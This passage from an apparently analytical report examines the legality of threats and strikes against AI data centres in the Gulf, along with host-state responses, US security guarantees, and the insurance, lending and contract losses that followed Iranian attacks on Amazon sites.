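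Under this rule, the Emirates could claim for G42's chips if another state destroyed them, but the United States could not claim for the fall in value of Microsoft's investment in G42. G42's plan to become an American company would change this only if it moved the company's legal seat, and adding American shareholders would not be enough. Even then, if a subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi still owned the chips, the Emirates would probably still be the state entitled to claim for them. The United States could claim for equipment that OpenAI or Oracle owned directly.

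Barcelona Traction concerned a bankruptcy, and the judges treated aggression differently. They said that states owe every other state a duty not to commit aggression, so all states have a legal interest in that duty being observed. Japan, SoftBank's home state, could therefore object to an unlawful strike on Stargate UAE even if it had no right to claim for SoftBank's losses. Investors can also negotiate their own protection, and the judges pointed to the growing number of treaties that provide it.

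### When a threat alone is unlawful

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that threatening force is unlawful under the Charter if using that force in the same circumstances would be unlawful. A state may announce that it will defend itself if attacked, but it may not threaten to bomb its neighbour to make it give up a province.

Training an AI model is not a use of force, so bombing a data centre to stop a peaceful training run would be unlawful without the host state's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. Threatening to bomb it would also be unlawful, even if the threatening state hopes never to act or only wants to secure inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If Beijing warned only OpenAI that it would bomb a data centre in the Emirates, it would still be threatening force against the Emirates. Most lawyers understand "force" to mean armed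 force, so an American threat to refuse export licences would not break the ban on threatening force.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could reply that a state facing a rival's superintelligence might have no means of defending itself by the time an attack came. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but during a training run there is usually no attack, only a capability that someone might later use for one. Israel made a similar argument after bombing Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado think the Oil Platforms judgment seems to rule out even anticipatory self-defence. The judges also called the test of necessity "strict and objective", so a sincere belief among Chinese leaders that their country was in danger would not be enough. China's case would be stronger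 if Washington had announced that it would use the finished system to disable China's nuclear forces.

A treaty might authorise such action in advance. Article XII of the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let members take "necessary and proportionate" action against anyone if credible evidence showed they were developing superintelligence in breach of its rules. Members would agree not to treat such action as aggression. Between members, this might count as prior consent, though lawyers could object that states cannot contract out of the UN Charter's ban on force. The draft also covers action against states that have not joined, which would not have consented. A coalition that bombed a data centre in a neutral country on this basis would still need a valid claim of self-defence or the approval of the Security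 Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

Governments sometimes make threats even though they are unlawful, but the law affects what others can do about them. In Resolution 2817, the Security Council condemned threats as well as actions aimed at closing the Strait of Hormuz. A threatened state can ask for similar condemnation or for help with its defences, but it usually cannot strike first, because a threat is not itself an armed attack.

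Iran's threat of 3 April is harder to classify because Iran was warning against an expected American attack on its power and desalination plants. Iran had a right to defend itself against such an attack, but the site it threatened was in the Emirates, which had not attacked Iran. The threat was therefore probably unlawful towards the Emirates, whatever Iran's complaint against the United States.

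### Military objectives in wartime

Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict also applies, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Under that law, whether a target is lawful does not depend on whether the state striking it had a right to fight. Just Security's legal analysis of the Amazon strikes covers only the law of armed conflict.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would give a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. For a data centre, lawyers look mainly at how armed forces are using it and how they intend to use it.

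Amazon's share in the Pentagon's cloud contract does not settle this, because the test applies to each building. Amazon has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). The contract makes it likely that some of them do military work, but it does not show which. Just Security stresses that the particular site's contribution must be "actual and discernible". In their list of 31 March, the Revolutionary Guards disregarded this requirement and named whole companies for suspected support of American intelligence operations, as Simanjuntak reported for the Asia Society.

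The first half of the test is fairly easy to meet. A data centre contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel files for civilian park rangers. The second half depends more on the circumstances, because destroying the data centre must give the attacker a definite advantage, and a possible one is not enough. Lawyers writing in Just Security think that destroying one data centre would usually meet this requirement even if the enemy had copies of its data elsewhere. But the advantage would be small, which matters when the attacker weighs it against harm to civilians.

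In a war, these rules would apply to a frontier training site. According to Just Security, a data centre is not a target merely because it trained a military model in the past; it must still have a present or planned military use. If an army had ordered the model being trained, the site would probably qualify as a target. If a company was training a general model to sell to anyone, including armies, an enemy would struggle to show that attacking the site offered more than a speculative advantage. Fear that the model might one day make its owner dominant would not by itself make the site a target.

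### The rule on doubt and the verdict on Iran

An attacker often cannot tell what a data centre is doing. Under the prevailing rule, it must treat an object as civilian when in doubt. Commanders are never completely certain, so lawyers consider how much doubt remained, how valuable the target was and how much harm a mistake would do to civilians. In Iran's case there was probably a great deal of doubt, as RUSI argued. State television came close to admitting this when it said the strikes were meant to identify the sites' role.

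Just Security's lawyers conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and almost certainly would not have gained one, but they cannot establish this from public information. Moffet and Travers, both of Queen's University Belfast, go further and call the strikes "likely war crimes". They see no indication of military use, and argue that an attack could have been indiscriminate even if there was some. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, accepts that mixed-use data centres can be legitimate targets. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that commercial sites supporting military AI may also qualify in some circumstances.

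A war crimes charge depends on what the commanders knew and intended, so a lack of public evidence about the buildings is not enough to support one. The narrower claim that Iran broke the law by attacking without enough information has better support.

### Sites with both military and civilian users

If enemy forces use part of a commercial data centre, the building and its connected servers become a military objective, according to Just Security. Lawyers disagree about what duties the attacker then has to the other customers. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so whether an attack is lawful can depend on which losses count as civilian harm.

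When an attacker cannot hit the military part of a building separately, the United States and Israel do not count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and would also require the attacker to consider less destructive means, such as disabling the military servers with a cyber operation. All three count injuries to people in or near the building and damage to neighbouring civilian property.

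For example, an enemy might discover that one of the two 100-megawatt buildings in the first phase of Stargate UAE was running American military software alongside civilian work. The enemy could ignore the loss of the building's civilian servers under the American view, but under the Red Cross view it would have to weigh that loss and might have to call off the strike if little of the building's work was military. Neither view would automatically make the second building a target.

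An attacker would have to count foreseeable deaths from lost services, such as those of patients who died because a strike shut down their hospital's systems. Inconvenience alone does not count, so Just Security would disregard the trouble people in Dubai had with their banking apps unless it led to physical harm. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function that injures nobody counts, or whether the law protects data as an object.

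Moffet and Travers take a much stricter position than Just Security on buildings that house both military and civilian servers. They argue that bombs cannot hit only the military servers, and that the civilian harm would be hard to justify when the same building might support hospitals, transport or water supplies. Their argument is persuasive for a large cloud site that serves a whole city, but less so for one where the army is the main customer and the civilian work can easily move elsewhere.

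Governments can reduce the problem by keeping military computing separate, as South Korea did when it built a dedicated defence data centre. Moffet and Travers regard physical separation as a legal duty. Just Security's lawyers think the law requires only what is feasible, which could mean putting military servers in separate modules, or at least keeping military work out of buildings that hold health or banking data. UNIDIR leaves open whether strict separation is required and how to divide the work among host states, the states that use the site and the companies. The Emirates could write a ban on military work into Stargate UAE's leases and let inspectors check. An enemy would then have less reason to claim it thought the site was a military objective, though the operators would lose any military customers.

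## How host states respond

A government with a threatened data centre on its territory has five broad options. It can restrict or expel the company that uses the site, find a stronger state to defend it, protect the buildings, stay on good terms with rival powers so that none of them wants to attack, or strike back. The Emirates have tried the last four since March 2026, sometimes several in the same month, but have refused to restrict or expel companies whenever Iran has asked.

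| Response | Main cost to the host | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the tenant | Lost investment and a quarrel with the tenant's home state | Ends it if the threatener cared only about the tenant, but rewards threatening |
| Find a guarantor | Less freedom in foreign policy, and a share in the guarantor's quarrels | Makes an attack riskier, unless the two are already at war |
| Protect or spread out the site | Money, delay and lost efficiency | Makes an attack less likely to work, though a rival may strike before the work is finished |
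| Hedge between powers | Suspicion from the guarantor, which may hold back chips or arms | Gives the threatener something to lose |
| Retaliate | More attacks on a small and exposed country | Raises the price of an attack, if the host can reach something the attacker values |

### Restricting the tenant

In October 2026 Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of the Iranian parliament, advised "governments, funds, and firms" in the Gulf to "give no resources to any AI or data company aiding invasions", and specified finance, equity, land and energy. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that he also announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who cooperate with such companies. Because Gulf rulers control land and electricity, this was triadic coercion, unlike the April video about Stargate UAE, whose condition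 only Washington could meet.

They would still have to guess which companies Iran meant, and acting on almost any guess would be ruinous. The chips in the Emirates' new data centres are American, and so is much of the software. On 2 November, within two weeks of Ghalibaf's post, the Emirati state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership in Abu Dhabi. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, attended the signing and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies must have negotiated the deal well before Ghalibaf's threat, but the government went ahead with the ceremony.

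However, the Emirates have restricted companies at Washington's request, cutting AI ties with China in return for American chips. They will evidently limit who takes part in their AI industry if the state that supplies it demands this.

### Malaysia and its Chinese customers

Malaysia faces American demands, backed by economic pressure, over Chinese companies that rent computing in its data centres. American officials worry that these companies train models there and that some chips end up in China. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In June, the press reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to build AI models on rented Nvidia servers. The trade ministry replied that it was checking whether anyone had broken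 Malaysian law.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry introduced a permit for exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips, and required companies to give at least 30 days' notice. The permit made smuggling harder but did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stayed in Malaysia.

The Malaysian government was just as careful about Chinese hardware. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would use Huawei's AI chips in a national project, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In October Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included promises to cooperate on export controls.

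Malaysia therefore met the part of Washington's demand that customs officers could enforce, and avoided an open break with China, its largest trading partner. Such a compromise is possible when the pressure comes through export licences, because a licensing authority can reward partial compliance. An American threat to bomb a data centre in Johor unless a Chinese training run stopped would leave much less room for compromise. The government would have to find out what a tenant was computing, which port inspections would not reveal.

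Malaysia would also struggle to find a country to guarantee its defence against the United States. Under the Five Power Defence Arrangements, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have agreed to consult if someone attacks Malaysia. They have not promised to fight, and all four are close partners of the United States.

### Retaliating and hedging

The Emirates struck back at Iran, reportedly bombing Iranian energy sites, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). In August they also suspended all trade and financial transactions with Iran, reportedly at Washington's request. This was a serious measure because about a third of Iran's imports had come through the Emirates in 2024. The attacks continued, however, and by the end of September the International Maritime Organization had recorded at least 17 Iranian attacks on tankers in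 or near Emirati waters since the war began.

By then the Emirates had softened their tone again. A state eventually has to deal with an attacker that is also its neighbour, even if its guarantor would prefer otherwise. Sheikh Khaled met Iran's President Pezeshkian at a summit in New Delhi, and the presidential adviser Anwar Gargash said at the United Nations that "Geography leaves us no alternative to engagement".

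Commercial ties with Iran did not protect the Emirates. Before the war they were wary of confronting Tehran, and Dubai's special economic zones had long helped Iranian businesses evade sanctions. Iran nevertheless fired more at them than at any other country. RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* (2026) gives the Emirati defence ministry's estimate of 550 ballistic missiles and 2,200 drones up to the ceasefire of 8 April. It attributes Iran's choice partly to the Emirates' growing military cooperation with Israel, which Iran wanted to deter.

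In Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* (2026), June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, doubts that American pressure will end the Gulf's technology business with China, and describes the Gulf's approach as hedging between the two powers. The evidence that the Emirates are hedging in this way is mixed. They have diversified their arms suppliers by buying Korean interceptors, forming joint ventures with Italian and French companies and signing a ten-year agreement with Ukraine on military technology. But these partners are all friends of the United States, so the deals reduce the Emirates' dependence on Washington without giving Beijing a stake in their safety. These deals would be of little use if China threatened Stargate UAE.

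### Protecting the buildings

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September cites six people familiar with the review. The 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and the first gigawatt would stay in Abu Dhabi with extra protection. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground construction. They might put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east.

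Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision, or what it would cost. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were "subject to continuous review". Two months later Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of the government's cyber-security council, called data centres "critical national infrastructure". He wanted protection to extend to substations, cable routes, undersea links and every supplier with remote access to a site's systems, Khaleej Times reported.

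Moving military data into mountains would also separate it from civilian work, as Moffet and Travers think the law requires. The military sites would become clearer targets, but also the best protected.

In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, written in the first week of the war, Marks argues that a data centre is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than an oil refinery or a desalination plant. He wants governments to put data centres under the air defences that already cover those sites. Doing so would make data centres safer than Amazon's buildings were on 1 March, but the damage to Emirati sites under those defences suggests that they could still suffer lasting harm. Debris from intercepted drones damaged the Habshan gas plant twice, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the plant will not be fully operational until 2027. Repairs to the country's main aluminium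 smelter will cost an estimated $400 million.

Marks' other example is Aramco, Saudi Arabia's oil company. In 2019 a drone and cruise missile attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day in one morning, and Aramco recovered because it had spare capacity and reserves. A Gulf government can similarly protect its public services by mirroring them at several sites. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, for example, processes more than ten million transactions a year for residents, and Marks wants such systems to be able to switch to a backup abroad within minutes. Backup is harder for a developer in the middle of a frontier training run, which needs a very large block of spare chips that few companies leave idle.

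Dispersal also complicates the kind of threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. If the Emirates split four of their five planned gigawatts among several places, a rival would have more sites to watch and would need to destroy more of them to be sure of stopping a run. Satellites would also see less of any site that was buried. A rival that already suspected a secret project might take the construction as proof and act before the tunnels were finished. Inspections could reassure the rival, but the host would have to accept them at the sites it had hidden.

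### What the United States has promised Gulf states

Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate for an attack on someone else. A host state that relies on it needs its enemies to believe that the guarantor will treat an attack on the host as an attack on itself. The most explicit US promise of this kind in the Gulf is *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha.

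The order commits the United States to regard any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security. After such an attack, the United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures", which may be diplomatic, economic and, if necessary, military. American officials must also maintain joint contingency plans with Qatar. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed the order on 1 October as an important step in the two countries' defence partnership.

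The order does not define critical infrastructure, and infrastructure "of the State of Qatar" could mean either property the state owns or anything the country depends on. The difference hardly matters for a missile strike on a private data centre in Doha, because the order covers armed attacks on Qatari territory, whoever owns the building. The reference to infrastructure matters more for a cyberattack, in which nobody crosses the border, and for cables or gas platforms outside territorial waters. In each case the promise still applies only to an armed attack, and covert sabotage of a model would probably not count as one.

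Washington also keeps a wide choice of responses. It could respond to the destruction of a data centre with sanctions and still keep its word. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that lost its chips could not use it to demand protection or compensation.

Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* compares the order's breadth with that of America's treaties with NATO, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. The Senate approved those treaties, but Congress had no formal part in the promise to Qatar. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a national commitment to use American forces abroad requires action by both the executive and legislative branches. The order's use of "shall" may still bind the United States under international law, because the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a state can bind itself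 by a unilateral declaration if it intends to. Domestically, though, the next president could easily reverse the promise, as CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes.

The other Gulf states that matter here have weaker undertakings:

| Host state | American undertaking | Promise if the host comes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | To treat the attack as a threat to the United States and take appropriate measures |
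| Bahrain | Security agreement, 2023 | To consult at a senior level |
| United Arab Emirates | Defence cooperation agreement, in force since 2019, and later partnership titles | No duty to defend |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, 2025, and status as a major non-NATO ally | None in the published summary |

The Emirati agreement runs for 15 years and is "not a mutual defense treaty", according to the Congressional Research Service. The UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation* says it allows joint training and the storage of American equipment in the country. President Biden named the Emirates a major defence partner in 2024, and a letter of intent in May 2025 added a "roadmap" for closer military cooperation. NewsNation's *Pentagon touts major defense partnership with United Arab Emirates* notes that the United States had a similar pact only with India. In June 2026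 Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited and "reaffirmed the U.S. commitment to the security of the Emirates", a phrase that does not specify what Washington would do.

Saudi Arabia signed its agreement in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes easier access for American arms companies, Saudi payments towards American costs and a memorandum giving the kingdom access to American AI systems, but it contains no promise to defend the country. Trump also made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally during the visit. That status brings military and economic privileges but no security commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*.

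The published terms of these undertakings do not mention data centres. Protection for Stargate UAE would depend on what Washington chose to do at the time, and on the interceptors and American troops nearby. The difference in wording mattered little in 2026. Iran fired at Qatar on the first day of the war, despite the executive order, and hit Amazon's sites in countries with no such order. The United States had just begun bombing Iran, so a promise of American military action could hardly deter it. The order might work better against a state at peace with Washington, such as China, but this is untested.

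Emirati leaders responded to the attacks by moving closer to the United States, their security guarantor. "We will double down on our relationship with the United States," Gargash said in early April. Reem Al-Hashimy, the minister for international cooperation, used almost the same words. Asked whether the attacks might make the Emirates reconsider hosting American bases, she answered "Quite the contrary," according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Strikes Backfire*. Between the start of the war and September, the US administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the Emirates worth about $8.6 billion, including a $2.1 billion system for stopping small drones.

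A host state's security guarantor can also have plans for the site that the host would reject. After an American congressman raised the idea of blowing up Taiwan's chip factories, the island's defence minister said his forces would not let anyone do so.

### Kuwait's tankers under the American flag

In 1987 Kuwait obtained American protection for specific property, eleven of its oil tankers. During the Iran-Iraq war Kuwait lent Iraq money and let Iraqi supplies through its ports, and from late 1986 Iran singled out ships that traded with Kuwait. Kuwait asked both superpowers for help, and the Soviet Union agreed to charter three tankers to it. The United States did not want the Soviet navy guarding Gulf oil, and in March 1987 it agreed to protect the eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag. Kuwait's state tanker company transferred them to a Delaware company so that they could join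 the US register.

The US Navy began escorting the reflagged Kuwaiti tankers in July 1987. Two of them featured in the Oil Platforms case. The *Bridgeton* struck a mine on the first convoy, and a missile hit the *Sea Isle City* near an oil terminal, where the escorts did not protect it. Otherwise, Iran mostly left the escorted tankers alone and attacked other ships. By the usual count, it hit about 45 ships in 1986 and about 90 in 1987. The escorts did not make other ships safer, but they cannot have caused the whole increase, because Iraq was also attacking more ships that year and Iran was partly answering in kind.

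In April 1988, after the clash over the mined American warship, Washington expanded the guarantee by offering help to friendly neutral ships that asked for it. In July an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. The war ended the following month.

Kuwait got what it wanted by making two rivals compete to protect it. The Gulf states could try something similar with AI, since China would also like to supply their data centres. The Emirates have less of this leverage because they broke their AI ties with China, though they could presumably restore them.

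A data centre cannot be reflagged like a ship, and G42's plan to become an American company would not move its buildings. The closest equivalent to reflagging is the "digital embassy", a proposal from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia that would let a foreign government or company keep data stored in the Gulf under its own country's law. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* presents this as a way round regulatory obstacles. The arrangement would settle who may read the data, but it would not make a missile strike on the building an attack on the data's home country.

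Protecting the site would also be a longer commitment than escorting a tanker through the Gulf, because a data centre needs air defences for as long as it operates. If those defences worked, an attacker might do what Iran did in 1987 and choose a less protected target, such as a smaller company's data centre or the power lines that serve the defended one.

### Whether data centres bind the guarantor

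Some advocates of American data centres in the Gulf hoped the centres would have a similar effect to the flags. When the large deals were made in 2025, some observers suspected that Gulf rulers wanted to secure American protection for a time when their oil would matter less. Shortly before the war, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin wrote for CSIS, the Washington think tank, that if computing becomes as important as oil, it will bind Washington to the Gulf "much more tightly than current doctrine acknowledges".

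Brookings regards the same possibility as a danger, and its August 2026 paper compares it with the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan. If training clusters that are expensive and slow to replace gathered outside the United States, Washington might have to make additional security commitments to defend them. Host governments would also gain leverage, because a threat to cut off a site would carry more weight. Brookings does not predict this outcome, and thinks AI computing is unlikely to become as concentrated as chip-making. It also warns that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety, since even expensive defences may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

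The danger Brookings describes is therefore what a host state seeking protection wants from the arrangement. An American government would have to decide whether it wanted a site abroad that it could not do without. If it did, its threat to defend the site would be more believable, but a rival would also have more reason to believe that destroying the site would do serious harm.

So far, little evidence supports the hope that AI deals would secure American protection. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that the deals did not bind the United States to the Gulf's defence. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh instead had to cope with the consequences of a war that the United States had started. Bahrain hosts an American naval base and has built its digital strategy around the cloud since 2017. Amazon opened the region's first very large cloud site there in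 2019. Even so, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after the ceasefire had collapsed.

This test is unfair in one respect, because the damaged sites served ordinary customers and the United States could lose them without losing ground in AI. A site that held a large part of a leading developer's chips would matter far more. But the hope of American protection has little basis in the existing contracts. In War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), Kody McKinley, a former US special operations soldier, argues that American-backed data centres are taking over some of the work that military bases once did. The United States gains influence because it can audit or revoke access to chips, models and cloud services. McKinley points out that these arrangements are not treaties. They give the United States leverage over its hosts without obliging it to protect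 them.

### The dispute over the Gulf's AI plans

Marks recalls that before the war, Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment warned in the *Washington Post* that drones made the Emirates and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centres. The attacks on Amazon seemed to prove them right, and a common response in Washington was to propose moving AI work somewhere safer.

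Mohammed Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, disagreed in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026). He wrote that the proposal rested on the beliefs that the Gulf is too unstable for critical infrastructure and that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. He considers the second belief false. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty" (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

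Events since March partly support him. Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has continued without widespread stoppages, according to analysts EnterpriseAM interviewed in October. This shows that governments and companies still want the sites, though much of the money was already committed when the war began. It is not evidence that the sites could withstand an attack.

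In *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, written for the Arab Gulf States Institute, Yasir Atalan expects the Gulf's AI plans to be delayed and diversified rather than abandoned. He wants governments to classify AI campuses, cable landing stations and their power systems as a single kind of critical infrastructure, with compulsory risk assessments and emergency plans. He also wants layered defences against drones, and wants Gulf states to be able to take over one another's computing after an attack, so that an Emirati service could switch to Saudi or Qatari machines. He would add backup capacity in places such as the United States, India, Singapore and Turkey.

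The regional part of this plan looks the hardest to achieve. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, notes that Soliman had earlier called for shared Gulf AI infrastructure too, and finds no sign that governments were taking up the idea. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh compete to be the region's AI centre and have backed opposing sides in Yemen. The war also hit all the Gulf states at once, so a neighbour's data centre might be out of action when it was needed.

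Backup capacity abroad would offer more protection against a threat to a training run, since a developer with spare chips in Texas could continue the run there. But a developer that can leave easily has less reason to stay, and Washington has less reason to defend a site that its companies can do without. A host state that wants American protection for its data centre may therefore prefer to remain hard to replace, even though that makes the site a better target.

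## How owners, lenders, insurers and customers respond

A threat against a site can cost its owner a great deal of money even if the threatening state never acts on it. An insurer can raise its premiums, a lender can hold back the next instalment, and a customer can move its work to another country.

### Insurance, loans and customers

Ordinary commercial policies, including property and business-interruption insurance, usually exclude war damage, so an owner who wants protection against missiles has to buy separate war cover. An S&P Global Ratings analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* said this cover cost well under 1% of a property's value in the Gulf in peacetime, and typically 6% to 8% as the war entered its second month. Many businesses had dropped it earlier because they thought the region was safe. The Fairmont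 the Palm, a Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the war, had insurance against terrorism and sabotage but not against war.

At those rates, a year's war cover for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, which has an estimated value of $30 billion, would cost between $1.8 billion and $2.4 billion. A gigawatt of equipment running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost roughly $440 million at an assumed five cents per kilowatt-hour. The insurance would therefore cost more than cheap Gulf energy saves. This estimate is rough, because the quoted rates applied to ordinary real estate in the middle of a war, and few insurers would take on such a large risk. An owner might also insure only part of the site. Large customers can negotiate lower premiums. When insurers demanded a much higher premium for the Emirates airline fleet, its broker objected, some insurers withdrew,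 and the lead underwriter settled for a smaller increase.

A typical project loan requires the borrower to insure the asset, so an owner who cannot buy adequate cover because of a threat may be in breach. Lenders pay out construction loans in stages and can often refuse the next payment if the borrower's circumstances have seriously worsened. A lender that continues to lend may ask for a higher interest rate or a guarantee from the borrower's parent company.

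Governments can absorb much of this pressure. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) describes a $40 billion American facility that provides reinsurance, or insurance for insurers, against war risks to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The insurers Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway backed it. A government could offer something similar to keep a data centre project going. The Abu Dhabi government partly owns the two banks behind Khazna's ten-year loan and would not want them to abandon the country's main AI project. Private financial pressure is therefore likely to be weakest at state-backed sites such as Stargate UAE and strongest at sites run by smaller private operators.

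Customers can react faster than investors. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems out of Amazon's damaged region overnight, according to daily.dev. Others may have no lawful way to move their data abroad, even in an emergency. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, notes that Gulf governments require some public-sector data to stay in the country. Contractors that bid for government work often have to store their data locally too. If these customers keep their backups near the original data, one attack can destroy both.

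Investors seem to have paid little attention to these dangers before 2026. The insurance broker Howden calculated that data-centre capacity 10 to 15 kilometres from active conflict zones in 2025 equalled about 60% of the amount recorded over the previous five years, according to the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság (*Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat*, 2026).

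### Who bears the loss

A typical cloud contract promises a level of availability and credits the customer's bill if the provider misses it. A force majeure clause usually excuses the provider when the cause is outside its control, and the contract leaves customers responsible for their own backups. A customer that kept the only copy of its data in a bombed data center loses the data and gets little more than relief from the fees.

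Abuwasel, whose firm litigates in the Emirates, thinks courts there may treat providers more harshly. In 2017 three levels of Dubai courts ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight because Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The judges held that the company had promised a result, not just its best efforts, and that the disruption was foreseeable because the parties had signed the contract during a war. Abuwasel expects courts to reason the same way about a bombed data centre, so the provider would have to refund its customers and absorb its own costs.

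The comparison fits contracts signed since the war began much better than older ones, because the parties to older contracts could reasonably say they had signed in a country at peace. Many cloud contracts are also governed by foreign law. Still, providers now have a good reason to add explicit war clauses that move the risk to customers.

Leases and loans spread the rest of the loss, usually on the terms below. Individual contracts vary, and those for Stargate UAE are not public.

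| Party | Loss it usually bears | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Rebuilding and lost rent | War cover, if the owner bought it |
| Owner of the chips | Replacing them | War cover, or a lease that obliges the user to keep paying |
| Company leasing the chips | Payments for chips it can no longer use | Its own war cover |
| Cloud provider | Repairs, waived fees and refunds | A force majeure clause |
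| Customer | Lost data, interrupted business and moving costs | Backups elsewhere, and credits |
| Lender | Unpaid debt if the borrower fails | Guarantees from a parent company or government |
| Ordinary property insurer | Usually nothing, because of the war exclusion | Not applicable |

If G42, an Emirati company, owns the chips in Abu Dhabi and has not bought war insurance, it would bear most of the direct loss from a strike there. OpenAI would lose computing time and have to find a replacement, but it might not lose any equipment.

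### What the strikes cost Amazon

Amazon has not published a separate figure for the damage. Its first-quarter report to the American securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026), includes the charges for the damaged data centres in other operating expenses, along with unrelated items. These expenses totalled $447 million, up from $308 million a year earlier, and equalled about 3% of the $14.2 billion operating income that AWS earned in the quarter. Amazon spent $43.2 billion in cash on capital projects over the same three months, or about $480 million a day.

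Amazon also cancelled all usage charges in its Emirati region for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026), though the estimate is not Amazon's own. On 30 April the company announced that it had suspended billing in both damaged regions until it could restore normal service. At $150 million a month, six months of waived fees would come to $900 million. The actual loss was probably smaller, since customers who moved to other Amazon regions kept paying there.

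Investors were not alarmed for long. CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon's shares fell 1.6% in early trading after the announcement, while Abuwasel, writing on 12 March, said they rose about 3% after the attack. Both can be right if they cover different moments. Amazon (2026) later reported that AWS's operating income rose to $16.6 billion in the second quarter, from $10.2 billion a year earlier.

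Some customers did much worse than Amazon. On 15 September AWS announced that, for one of its three Emirati availability zones, it could not recover anything customers had stored only there (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahraini region was in effect offline. Nobody has published a total for customers' losses. First Abu Dhabi Bank and ADCB, which provided Khazna's loan, were among the customers with outages in March, so they were exposed to the danger both as lenders to one operator and as customers of another.

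These figures suggest that a threat against an ordinary cloud site puts little financial pressure on a very large owner. Stargate UAE would be different, because it costs more than 60 times Amazon's entire expense line for the quarter and G42 is a much smaller company than Amazon.

### Decisions and forecasts since March

By the end of April, AWS was "strongly" recommending that customers move everything they could still reach out of the damaged regions, according to Tom's Hardware. In September it said that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions. It has not published where they went or how many plan to come back.

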